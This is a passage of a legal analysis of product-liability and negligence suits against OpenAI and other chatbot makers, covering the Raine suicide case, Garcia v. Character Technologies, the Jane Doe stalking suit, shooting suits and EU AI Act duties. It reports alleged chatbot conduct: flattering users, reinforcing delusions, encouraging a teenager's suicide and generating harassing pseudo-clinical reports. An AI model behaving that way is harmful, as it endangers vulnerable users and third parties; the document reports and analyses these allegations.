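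- In late April 2025, less than three weeks after the death, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o too flattering. In a follow-up post in early May, it wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its work.
- On 26 August 2025, the day the parents sued, it published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could weaken in long ones.

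By April 2025, OpenAI knew that people used ChatGPT for emotional support and that some became dependent on it. These publications do not establish that OpenAI knew, before Adam Raine died, that its safeguards weakened in long conversations. His parents would need internal documents or test results to show that, which plaintiffs usually get through pre-trial disclosure.

Fortune (2025) describes a RAND study, also published on 26 August, which found a need for "further refinement" in how ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions about suicide. The researchers put 30 questions to each chatbot 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude handled the least and most dangerous questions much as clinicians would want, but the chatbots were inconsistent on those in between. A builder could have run this test at any time, but because it used isolated questions, it would have missed a failure that appears only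 after weeks of conversation.

### Two tests for a defective design

California plaintiffs can prove a design defect in either of two ways, which the state's Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

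The first test suits simple failures, such as a parked car catching fire, that jurors can judge without an expert. In 1994 the same court limited the test to cases in which everyday experience is enough to judge the design, and OpenAI could argue that few people have settled expectations about how a language model should respond over months of conversation. The parents can reasonably reply that an ordinary parent surely expects a mass-market homework tool not to encourage a child's suicide. That reply works if the jury accepts their account of the chats, but it is weaker in some of the other suits against OpenAI, in which adults say that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions, because people probably disagree about how firmly a chatbot should contradict a user's delusions.

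Under the risk-benefit test, a court looks for a safer alternative. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) points out that no engineer writes a language model's individual sentences, and that even its builder often can't explain why it produced one. A plaintiff therefore can't point to a faulty line of code. But people at OpenAI chose most of the features challenged in the California suits. The plaintiffs' petition lists a memory that stores intimate details, a human-like manner, flattery, and a tendency to prolong conversations. An engineer can change each of these without knowing why the model produced a particular word.

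The parents' proposed safeguard, a system that ends dangerous conversations, would also end some that are not dangerous, and how many depends on its error rate. Suppose 0.15% of 700 million weekly users, or 1.05 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning. A detector that caught all of them and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else would flag about eight million people a week, of whom only 13% would have shown those signs.

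With that many false alarms, ending every flagged conversation or sending the police would be a bad idea. It would interrupt novelists at work and cut off people who had finally mentioned a dark thought. Showing a crisis line does almost no harm, so it makes sense even when most flags are wrong. Repeated flags also deserve more weight than a single one. If OpenAI's count of referrals in Adam Raine's case is right, its software had far more evidence than one ambiguous sentence, and a design that escalated after the fifth or the twentieth flag would have avoided most of the false alarms. Escalation could mean dropping the friendly manner, refusing to discuss the subject further, passing the chat to a trained person or, for a minor, telling a parent.

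OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, including alerts to parents when its system detects signs of acute distress in a teenager. Their introduction is fairly good evidence that such a design was feasible, but it doesn't prove that a careful company would have had one in April. Many American courts refuse to admit later improvements as proof of fault, because makers might otherwise hesitate to improve their products, but California admits them in strict liability cases.

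### What a useful warning would have been

A maker can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk that it knew about or that the best science of the time would have revealed. OpenAI warned users about wrong answers, which they can check against another source, but the parents allege dependence and encouragement. A person in distress who reads that he should verify ChatGPT's output does not learn about that danger, and he has no source against which to check a reply that agrees with his despair.

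A better warning might have told parents that teenagers confide in chatbots, that long conversations can weaken the safeguards, and which signs to look for. Experiments on general disclaimers give little reason to think that one more line under the text box would have helped. The Raines will also have to show that a proper warning would have made a difference.

Charbel Habib, a Lebanese father who sued OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son Mathias in April 2026, said that his family had not been worried about the chatbot and that his son wouldn't have touched it had he known of a risk (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Such statements are sincere, but a grieving parent can hardly know what a warning would have changed. News coverage of the Raine suit had also made the danger much more widely known by April 2026. That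 strengthens the case that OpenAI should have acted, though it also makes it harder to argue that the public needed a warning.

Habib's case also shows that the misuse defence may cover little. According to his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), the boy had no history of mental health problems, and ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. If this is accurate, OpenAI could not cite earlier symptoms, and there was no safeguard for him to bypass when the conversations began.

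### Whether a chatbot is a product

The design tests apply only to products. American courts do not usually hold service providers to strict liability, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. If OpenAI wins this point, the families will lose their strict liability claims but not necessarily their negligence claims, because service providers must also take reasonable care. To prove negligence, the families would have to show what a careful company would have done, which Walters failed to do.

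American courts have long hesitated to treat words as products. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled on a suit by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, partly because it feared the effect on the free exchange of ideas, but it accepted that aeronautical charts were products and suggested that faulty software might be. A chatbot resembles the book because its output is text, but it also resembles software because the company designs how it remembers, flatters and keeps a person talking.

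*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known ruling on this. Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case on 21 May 2025 (ABC7 News, *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*, 2025). She treated the app as a product for claims based on defects in its design, but not for claims based on the ideas or expressions in its conversations. She also allowed claims against the two founders and against Google, which the family accused of substantially assisting the app.

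The line between design and expression is sensible but can be hard to draw. An age check is clearly design. Flattery depends partly on training choices and partly on what the words say. Lawyers could present the same sentence to a jury as "expression" or as the output of a system that someone tuned to agree with its users.

Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, a statement from an advocacy group and Garcia's co-counsel, praised the ruling as a new precedent. That somewhat overstates it, because Conway, a trial judge, had assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, and her decision doesn't bind a court in California. She refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court will test her reasoning in that case.

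Conway also left the free-speech question open. Character Technologies argued that its users have a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. She allowed the company to assert its users' rights, but at that stage she was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. The company's argument has some force, because readers have rights too, and a court that can penalise a company for its chatbot's words could in principle penalise it when the chatbot discusses suicide in a novel or a philosophy seminar. A rule requiring age checks or referrals to a human would burden readers' rights much less than a rule about which ideas a model may express.

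Builders may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Social media companies rely on it when users post harmful content. It fits a chatbot badly, because the builder's own system composes the reply. The model learned from other people's writing and responds to users' prompts, but these are weak grounds for treating its reply as someone else's, since human authors also learn from others' writing and respond to requests. In 2023 Justice Neil Gorsuch of the Supreme Court suggested during oral argument that the law does not protect text generated by AI. The Court did not rule on the question, and the National Law Review expects that the coordinated cases against OpenAI will have to address the defence.

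### The coordinated cases and the state suits

In November 2025, plaintiffs in other suits asked California's courts to handle eight cases over ChatGPT together. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy granted it for twelve cases, including the Raines' case, and paused them all until another judge took over. The coordinated proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431. One judge manages the disclosure of evidence and rules on the shared legal questions, but each family still has to prove its own case.

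The Raines' reasons for opposing coordination do not appear in Murphy's order, but their case was the oldest, and coordination can delay the case that is furthest along. Families who sue later probably benefit, since they can use evidence that others have already fought for. The cases also differ in ways that matter to the misuse defence. Five of the original eight concern deaths, and only two of the people who died were minors, so the rule about parental consent is irrelevant to most of them.

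Focal News reports that the proceeding had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman by 1 December 2026. The outlet still lists whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question, and a ruling on it would affect all 33 suits. In April 2026, a judge let the claims proceed in a separate federal suit over a killing, but decided only that they need not wait for a similar state case.

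On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts, following Florida's suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states share counsel and that large parts of their complaints are identical. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that ChatGPT was safe, while the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

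The misuse defence is much weaker against a claim of deception. If a company told parents that a product was suitable for children when it was not, the statement was false regardless of how any child used the product. An attorney general also doesn't usually have to prove that the statement caused a particular death. But the states have to identify claims that were misleading, and general statements about a commitment to safety may be too vague. OpenAI's age ratings for its app, 12+ and 13+, are more specific.

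These suits could lead to nine different answers about similar statements. They could also change the product faster than the private suits, because a state can ask a court to order changes to how a company operates, while a family mostly recovers money.

### Rane on who can foresee what

Sunayana Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026) offers a general theory of these disputes. Ordinary people predict one another fairly well because they share bodies, experiences and a sense of what is normal, but the same instincts mislead them about a chatbot that sounds human. Builders can study how a system behaves, but testing delays release and the findings may later count against them. So the people best able to foresee harm have little reason to look for it. Rane wants regulators to require builders to test their systems and publish the results, and courts to judge each party by how responsibly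 it acted on what it knew or could have found out.

Her examples of strange behaviour include an experiment in which Anthropic put its model Claude in charge of a small shop and it stocked metal cubes. Nobody could have predicted that particular purchase. A maker is not normally liable for what nobody could foresee, but a builder can foresee a kind of failure without predicting the conversation in which it will happen, just as an insurer knows roughly how many houses will burn down without knowing which ones. OpenAI can replay thousands of long conversations through a new model and count how often the safeguards fail, whereas Adam Raine's parents could not have done so even if they had read every chat.

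The claim about incentives needs qualifying, because makers are already legally expected to know what reasonable testing would have revealed, so ignorance is not a complete defence. Ignorance may still protect a company in practice, because plaintiffs have to show what a test would have found, and the company holds the data. OpenAI has also published more than this claim would predict, including the 0.15% estimate, which it had no evident duty to release. But it released that figure after it had been sued, and any plaintiff can now quote it, so a competitor might reasonably decide not to make such estimates.

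Rane also cites a case over Tesla's Autopilot, in which Tesla argued that the driver should have prevented a fatal crash. She writes that the jury found the argument unconvincing, but it put about two-thirds of the fault on the driver and one-third on Tesla. That supports the more moderate conclusion that a builder can owe a great deal for its share even when the user's carelessness is the larger cause. A jury could divide the blame similarly in a chatbot case, though it would probably judge a distressed teenager far more gently than a driver who took his eyes off the road.

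### Hindsight, and uses that somebody will always find

Everyone who judges *Raine* will know that Adam Raine died. In a 1995 experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, some participants decided whether a city should pay for a precaution against a flood, and three-quarters thought a flood too unlikely to justify it. Others learned that the city had decided not to pay and that a flood had followed, and most of them found the decision negligent. Instructions meant to counter this hindsight bias made no significant difference.

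Rane also reports that people rate a harm as more foreseeable when the victim is vulnerable, such as a child. That bias would work against OpenAI. The legal realists she discusses suspected that judges first decide who deserves blame and then call the harm foreseeable. She thinks this may not be bad, since it lets courts do justice when a technology is new. But a standard that becomes clear only after a death can't help a builder decide what to test before a release.

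The best way for a jury to avoid hindsight is to consider only what OpenAI had written and what its tests had found by 11 April 2025, the day Adam Raine died. That excludes the October estimate. Emotional reliance was foreseeable by then, since the company had discussed it eight months earlier. Whether the weakening of safeguards in long conversations was foreseeable remains uncertain until someone produces the internal tests or shows that OpenAI had run none.

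The other worry is that a product with enough users makes everything foreseeable. If one user in 100 million does some bizarre thing in a given week, it will happen about seven times a week among 700 million users. If a builder had to prevent everything that some user was certain to do, "reasonably foreseeable" would no longer exclude anything, and the builder's liability would be close to unlimited.

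Frequency and severity have to count as well as possibility. Judge Learned Hand's formula from 1947, a well-known way of describing negligence, does this by finding a lack of care when

B < P × L

Here *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of the harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. An extremely rare use has a tiny *P*, so only a precaution with a very small burden is worth taking. Conversations with signs of suicidal planning, at 0.15% of users a week, are 150,000 times as common as the invented one-in-100-million behaviour, and the possible loss is a life. Most of these conversations do not end in death, and a safeguard will prevent only some of the deaths that would otherwise occur, so the formula does not justify every precaution, but it justifies testing long conversations before release because the burden of a test is small and doesn't grow with the number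 of users.

Courts also have to decide how specifically to describe the use when asking whether it was foreseeable. OpenAI would ask whether it could foresee a minor using ChatGPT without permission and getting around its safeguards in a particular way, while the parents would ask whether it could foresee a distressed teenager confiding in ChatGPT. American courts generally require only that the type of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events, which favours the parents. Otherwise a maker could make almost any accident seem unforeseeable by adding details to its description.

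Rane proposes that builders could rebut a presumption against them by publishing their analyses and letting independent testers examine a representative sample of actual uses. This would reward companies for studying how their products are used, but it could also become a formality if a builder could commission an easy test and present the certificate in court. For ChatGPT, a representative sample would have to include use by teenagers and conversations that last for months. A company that left these out should get no credit for testing other uses.

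## Deliberate misuse: the stalking and shooting suits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents blame OpenAI for harm that their son did to himself. Other plaintiffs say that someone used ChatGPT against them or their relatives. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) counted more than 30 earlier suits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. Most of those suits were about ChatGPT. When the user meant to hurt someone else, the builder has a better excuse than OpenAI does in *Raine*, because another person chose to commit a crime. The excuse is weaker if the builder already knew about the user.

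### What Jane Doe reported

On 9 April 2026 a San Francisco woman sued OpenAI under the name Jane Doe. Edelson PC, which also represents the Raines, wrote her complaint, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026). It concerns her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur who came to believe, after using GPT-4o heavily for months, that he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. Doe alleges that the model's replies endorsed this belief and, by his own account, rated him a "level 10 in sanity". After she ended the relationship, he used ChatGPT to produce dozens of reports that looked like clinical assessments of her. One gave him an integrity score of 96% and gave her 26%. He sent such reports to her family, friends and business contacts.

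According to the complaint, OpenAI had several chances to stop him:

- On 28 August 2025 it deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appealed, and it rejected the appeal the same day.
- On 29 August it restored the account, told him the deactivation had been a mistake and apologised.
- Over the next few days he wrote to its trust and safety team to get his paid subscription back. One email linked to a report that named Doe. The team treated the matter as a login problem.
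- On 13 November Doe wrote to OpenAI herself. She named him, called him her stalker, described the reports and asked for a permanent ban.
- On 14 November OpenAI's support staff replied that her report was "extremely serious and troubling" and that they were reviewing it. She says she heard nothing more.

His messages grew more threatening, and police arrested him in January 2026. Prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial, but on 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him to a mental health facility.

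These are allegations, and some have better support than others. Doe had not seen his chats when she sued, but she had her own letter, OpenAI's reply and the emails to OpenAI that he had copied to her. OpenAI can easily check these, so she would have little reason to misquote them.

Her account of the August decision is weaker. She alleges that an employee restored the account despite conversations titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation". But she knows those titles from a screenshot the man sent around 25 September, almost four weeks after the decision, and elsewhere in the complaint she treats them as signs that he got worse after his return. In *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guesses that the second title refers to the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women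 suffocates foetuses.

Nathan Mubasher, a lawyer quoted in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, thinks the reinstatement will be "significantly harder to defend" than anything the AI did, because a human made the decision "with full information". Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much that employee knew. If the man's writing about suffocation had set off a false alarm about weapons, restoring the account may have been reasonable. The November letter is much stronger evidence against OpenAI because it named both the stalker and his victim, and no software had to interpret it.

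### The court's early order

The day after Doe sued, her lawyers asked for emergency measures in the *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026). They wanted OpenAI to block the man's access, make sure he had not opened new accounts, tell Doe if he tried to return, warn police and other potential victims if it had reason to think he was a threat, and hand over his chat logs.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May about a longer injunction, and to give Doe's lawyers the logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). A temporary order like this preserves the situation while a court considers the case, and is not a ruling on whether OpenAI did anything wrong.

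OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation. That is hard to reconcile with its reply to Doe in November, unless "the situation" means his release. It also told Bloomberg Government (*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, 2026) that it had kept improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. Given that suspension, the order to lock the account mainly prevented another reversal like the one in August. The logs probably matter more, since they could show what information OpenAI's reviewer had.

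OpenAI also objected that a total ban could violate the man's right to free speech. It relied on *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a law that barred registered sex offenders from social media. Volokh shares the concern, particularly because the man was not a party to the case and could not argue for himself. But he adds that OpenAI can choose to cut off a user without raising this problem. A builder therefore has more freedom than a judge to act on a victim's report.

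### Obstacles to Doe's claims

Doe could lose even if every allegation in the complaint is true. Volokh points out in *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that her injuries seem to be emotional, and courts seldom award damages for negligence without physical harm. He also cites free-speech rulings in which American courts refused to hold a video game's maker liable for a murder by a 14-year-old player, or a broadcaster liable when young viewers copied an attack from a television film.

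Those rulings fit Doe's case imperfectly, because a broadcaster doesn't know which viewer is dangerous, whereas Doe says she gave OpenAI a name and an email address. One of her claims, negligent entrustment, relies on that difference. The usual example is lending a car to a driver known to be drunk. The claim concerns the decision to lend, so Doe can direct it at the restored account rather than at the content of any reply. Whether it covers access to a chatbot is an open question.

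Volokh thinks defamation might be a better claim for Doe, because it allows damages for distress alone and because the originator of a false statement can be liable when someone else foreseeably repeats it. Doe's complaint did not include a defamation claim. She would have one advantage over Mark Walters, because many people received the reports about her. OpenAI could still argue that nobody would take a score sheet from an angry former boyfriend as fact.

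She also wants a court to stop ChatGPT from generating clinical-style analyses of identifiable people. Such an order would have blocked the reports, but it might also keep ChatGPT from answering a frightened woman who describes her partner's behaviour and asks whether it is abusive.

### Two shootings

Two people died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A student has pleaded not guilty to murder. The widow of one victim sued OpenAI in federal court, alleging that the student used ChatGPT to plan the attack. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, she argues that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026) reports a second suit, by survivor Reese Gourley.

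OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the widow's case, arguing that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

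Under American law, people generally have no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime. California's best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university therapist that he meant to kill a young woman and later killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

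OpenAI can reply that it is not anyone's therapist, though Doe accuses it of practising psychology without a licence. A Florida court also does not have to follow California's courts. If judges did extend *Tarasoff* to chatbots, that would help Doe more than the widow, because *Tarasoff* concerned a threat to one identifiable person.

OpenAI's argument that it "could not have known" is a stronger defense against the claim about warning than against the claim about design. If nothing in the chats gave away the plan, OpenAI could hardly have warned anyone, and at least one of the questions cited in the suit is one that any student might ask. But a builder with hundreds of millions of users can know that some of them will plan violence, even if it doesn't know which ones. That is enough to raise the question of whether it should have designed better ways to detect them.

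The suits over Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, allege that OpenAI had much more specific knowledge. A shooting there in February 2026 left nine people dead, many of them children, and families filed seven suits in San Francisco that April. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the families allege OpenAI had identified the shooter as a credible threat eight months earlier. They say it did not tell police because a report would have exposed how many ChatGPT conversations involve violence, and could have endangered its plans to go public. According to Michigan Public (2026), the suits describe a flag on the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and said it has a zero-tolerance policy on using its tools to assist violence.

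If the families can prove this, OpenAI will not be able to use its Florida argument in the same form. It could still argue that such flags are often wrong, or that eight months is a long time. The text of the conversations will matter a great deal, and it may soon be public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that a California judge has ordered their publication.

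A duty to report every flagged conversation to the police would be a mistake, because false alarms would probably outnumber real threats. A sensible duty would start with a trained person reading the conversation.

### A killer who was allegedly deluded

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, in August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to GPT-4o. According to the complaints, its replies reinforced his belief that friends and relatives were spying on him and trying to kill him.

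The killing was deliberate, but the use of ChatGPT that preceded it may not have been deliberate misuse. If the complaints are right, Soelberg misread the chatbot's output as proof of a plot that did not exist and acted on it, rather than going to the chatbot for help with a murder. The same is partly true of Doe's former boyfriend, who also used ChatGPT to write the material he harassed her with. A recent suit in North Carolina also involves both delusion and intent. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes allegations that ChatGPT reinforced a woman's delusions about her husband and then generated a plan to murder him.

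Adams's estate sued in state court. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) lists the case among those coordinated with *Raine*. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause that suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which lets a federal court, in exceptional circumstances, defer to a state court already handling much the same dispute.

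On 13 April 2026, Seeborg refused to halt the federal case because he had "substantial doubt" that the state case would settle everything in it, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The state case is about whether ChatGPT contributed to Adams's death, and the federal case is about whether it contributed to Soelberg's. Seeborg wrote that encouraging harm to others is "not necessarily coextensive" with encouraging self-harm, as quoted in The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His ruling allows both suits to continue but does not decide whether OpenAI is liable for either death.

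His distinction could still affect later cases, because a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the builder knew about. OpenAI published a good deal about emotional reliance before Soelberg died, which helps plaintiffs who say ChatGPT harmed its user. Adams's estate needs evidence that OpenAI also knew about the danger to people around a deluded user.

### How notice changes the builder's position

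A third person's crime can break the legal link between a company's carelessness and the victim's harm. Courts usually make an exception when that crime is the danger the company should have guarded against. For example, a landlord who ignores three reports of a broken front door may still be liable if a burglar comes in through it.

Proving what a builder knew is often the hard part. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), Peter Henderson, a legal scholar and computer scientist, discusses *Twitter v. Taamneh*, in which the Supreme Court held that social media companies were not liable for aiding Islamic State, partly because it was hard to prove they knew about the specific act. Henderson expected people who sue the maker of a language model to face a similar problem. He added that the maker could blame a user who had got around its safeguards.

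Florida may run into this difficulty. NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that the state's June 2026 suit accuses OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters. Such a claim normally requires proof that the defendant knew what it was assisting. Doe is better placed to prove knowledge because she can produce the letter she sent.

Notice that a user may be dangerous changes both sides of Learned Hand's formula, which compares a precaution's burden with the expected harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in a million is dangerous to somebody else and that reviewing an account takes ten minutes. Finding that user by checking all million accounts would take about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 working years. If one in 20 detailed reports from a named victim is accurate, finding a dangerous user from those reports takes about 20 reviews, or three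 hours and 20 minutes. Such a report raises the probability that the account's user is dangerous from one in a million to one in 20, and it greatly reduces the burden of finding that user.

Some reports will be false, and a stalker could file one to get his victim banned. That is a good reason to review a report before acting on it, but not to leave it unanswered.

### What a use policy can do

OpenAI's rules already forbade what Doe's former boyfriend was doing. Her complaint quotes terms that prohibit "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation" and profiling people by their social behaviour or personal traits.

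Nearly every large builder has such rules. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69, OpenAI's had 46, and that of Writer, a smaller company, had 14. Klyman found restrictions on harassment or abuse in 26 of the policies and on weapons in seven. The weapons count is probably too low, because he counted a restriction only when its wording was nearly identical to his category. The policies date from spring 2024, so builders may have revised them since.

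Builders make these rules binding by putting them in a licence or terms of service, which gives a use policy the legal force that Whisper's model card lacked. They enforce the rules by training models to refuse forbidden requests, filtering what the models produce, limiting how many requests a user can send, and closing accounts. Closing accounts works only if the builder runs the model itself, and twelve of the 30 developers let people download their main model and run it on their own computers.

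Even on a builder's own service, a use policy has large gaps. A banned user can try to open another account, so Doe wanted OpenAI to check for new ones. Under the policy, OpenAI may remove a stalker but doesn't promise his victim that it will, and she has no contract to enforce. She can still use the policy as evidence that OpenAI foresaw harassment. Klyman warns that stricter enforcement can shut out researchers and block beneficial uses.

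He also found that developers rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. OpenAI does publish reports on misuse, and in October 2025 it wrote that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. That figure covers organised groups, such as propaganda operations and scammers, so a stalking victim can't use it to judge her chances of getting help. It would be more useful to know how many people report a dangerous user each month, how quickly a person reads those reports, and how often OpenAI restores accounts it has closed.

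### Howard's objection

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, opposes making builders liable for what users do. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he argues that a model's creator cannot guarantee that people will use it harmlessly, just as the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor cannot. If the law held makers of general tools liable, he writes, only big businesses with "well funded legal teams" could create them. He would regulate applications instead, especially in risky fields such as health care, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

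OpenAI has made a similar argument in court against Nippon Life, an insurer that accuses it of practising law without a licence. OpenAI replied that the insurer should complain about the people who misuse ChatGPT to file faulty motions, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

Howard is right that nobody can guarantee harmless use, and his approach suits some of the earlier cases well. The federal rule on translated discharge instructions regulates an application by putting the duty on the hospital. A developer who releases a model for download is much like a company that sells word processors on disc, since neither can monitor or recall the copies.

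ChatGPT is different because OpenAI runs it as a service. The company holds the accounts, scans conversations for signs of danger, employs people to review what the scans find and can lock a user out immediately. Doe says OpenAI should have acted on one account after she reported it, and she isn't asking it to guarantee that no user will ever do harm. People also use ChatGPT directly, without a hospital or police force in between, so a law that regulated applications would have to regulate OpenAI as the company running one. Howard might answer that a general chatbot is not a high-risk application, but the shooting suits make that harder to defend.

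The distinction between a tool and a service does not settle everything, because Gmail is a service too. Volokh asks whether a court could likewise cut off a person's email, and few people would want Google to read every message in search of stalkers. A duty that applied only to companies that monitor their users could also give companies a reason not to monitor. It would be better to base the duty on specific information, whatever its source. A company that received a letter like Doe's would then have to read it and respond sensibly, whether or not it monitors its users.

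### The Senate proposal of September 2026

Congress could settle some of these questions before the courts do. In September 2026, several senators from both parties pushed to hold developers and users of advanced AI models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports their argument that liability would give companies more incentive to combat harms such as cyberattacks by rogue AI agents. The proposal goes further than the AI LEAD Act, an earlier bill from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that the Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims of chatbot harms sue developers.

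An attack by a rogue agent is a poor example of misuse, since the user may not have wanted the attack. A law that covers both rogue agents and stalkers should make clear which of them each provision applies to, because a user who loses control of an agent deserves different treatment from one who tries to frighten someone.

A builder's liability depends mostly on what a prosecutor or plaintiff would have to prove. If misuse alone were enough, a company could face charges over a user it had no way to identify, and Howard's warning about small developers would be justified, at least for those whose models count as advanced. Criminal law usually requires a guilty state of mind, such as knowledge or recklessness. Under that requirement, the widow in Florida would probably gain little, but a prosecutor could ask who at OpenAI read Doe's letter in November and what that person did next.

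## European law on foreseeable misuse and defective software

American courts are still deciding, case by case, what builders owe when people use their systems in unplanned ways, while European lawmakers have tried to define the duty in advance, mainly in two European Union laws. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, sets out what builders and deployers must do, and authorities can fine those who don't comply. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), or Product Liability Directive, lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation from its maker, and it now covers software. Both laws rely on foreseeable use, but they define it differently and cover different kinds of harm.

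### Two definitions in the AI Act

The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider (the Act's word for the builder) intends, including the context and conditions of use. The definition, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, bases that intention on the instructions for use, the "promotional or sales materials and statements" and the technical documentation. The European standards bodies had also counted promotional material as evidence.

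Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose which may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. A tenant who translates a lease with a tourist app fits this definition. So does a fraudster who uses the app to write fake rental offers, because the definition does not require good faith. The standards bodies would have let makers ignore most abuse of that kind.

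Lawyers have complained that these definitions are vague. The definition of intended purpose names the provider as the party whose intention counts, which answers the objection in White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) that the definition of misuse doesn't explain whether that party is the provider, the deployer or somebody else. The handbook is more persuasive when it says that such definitions raise as many questions as they answer. Defining foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour is close to circular, and it leaves builders unsure how common a behaviour has to be before it counts.

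Defenders of the open wording usually reply that no legislator can list every misuse, and that courts have long applied equally open terms such as "reasonable care". This reply is adequate for a travel app, whose builder can read complaints and see how people use it, but weaker for a general chatbot, which has no clear purpose to measure misuse against.

### What builders of high-risk systems must do

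Most of the Act's duties on foreseeable misuse apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a product that already needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which includes screening job applicants, evaluating evidence in criminal investigations and helping authorities examine asylum applications.

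Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to manage its risks for as long as it is in use. The provider must identify the risks of intended use, estimate the risks of intended use and foreseeable misuse, and study what happens after release. It should remove risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control those that remain, then inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. It must also test the system before release against measures it has set in advance.

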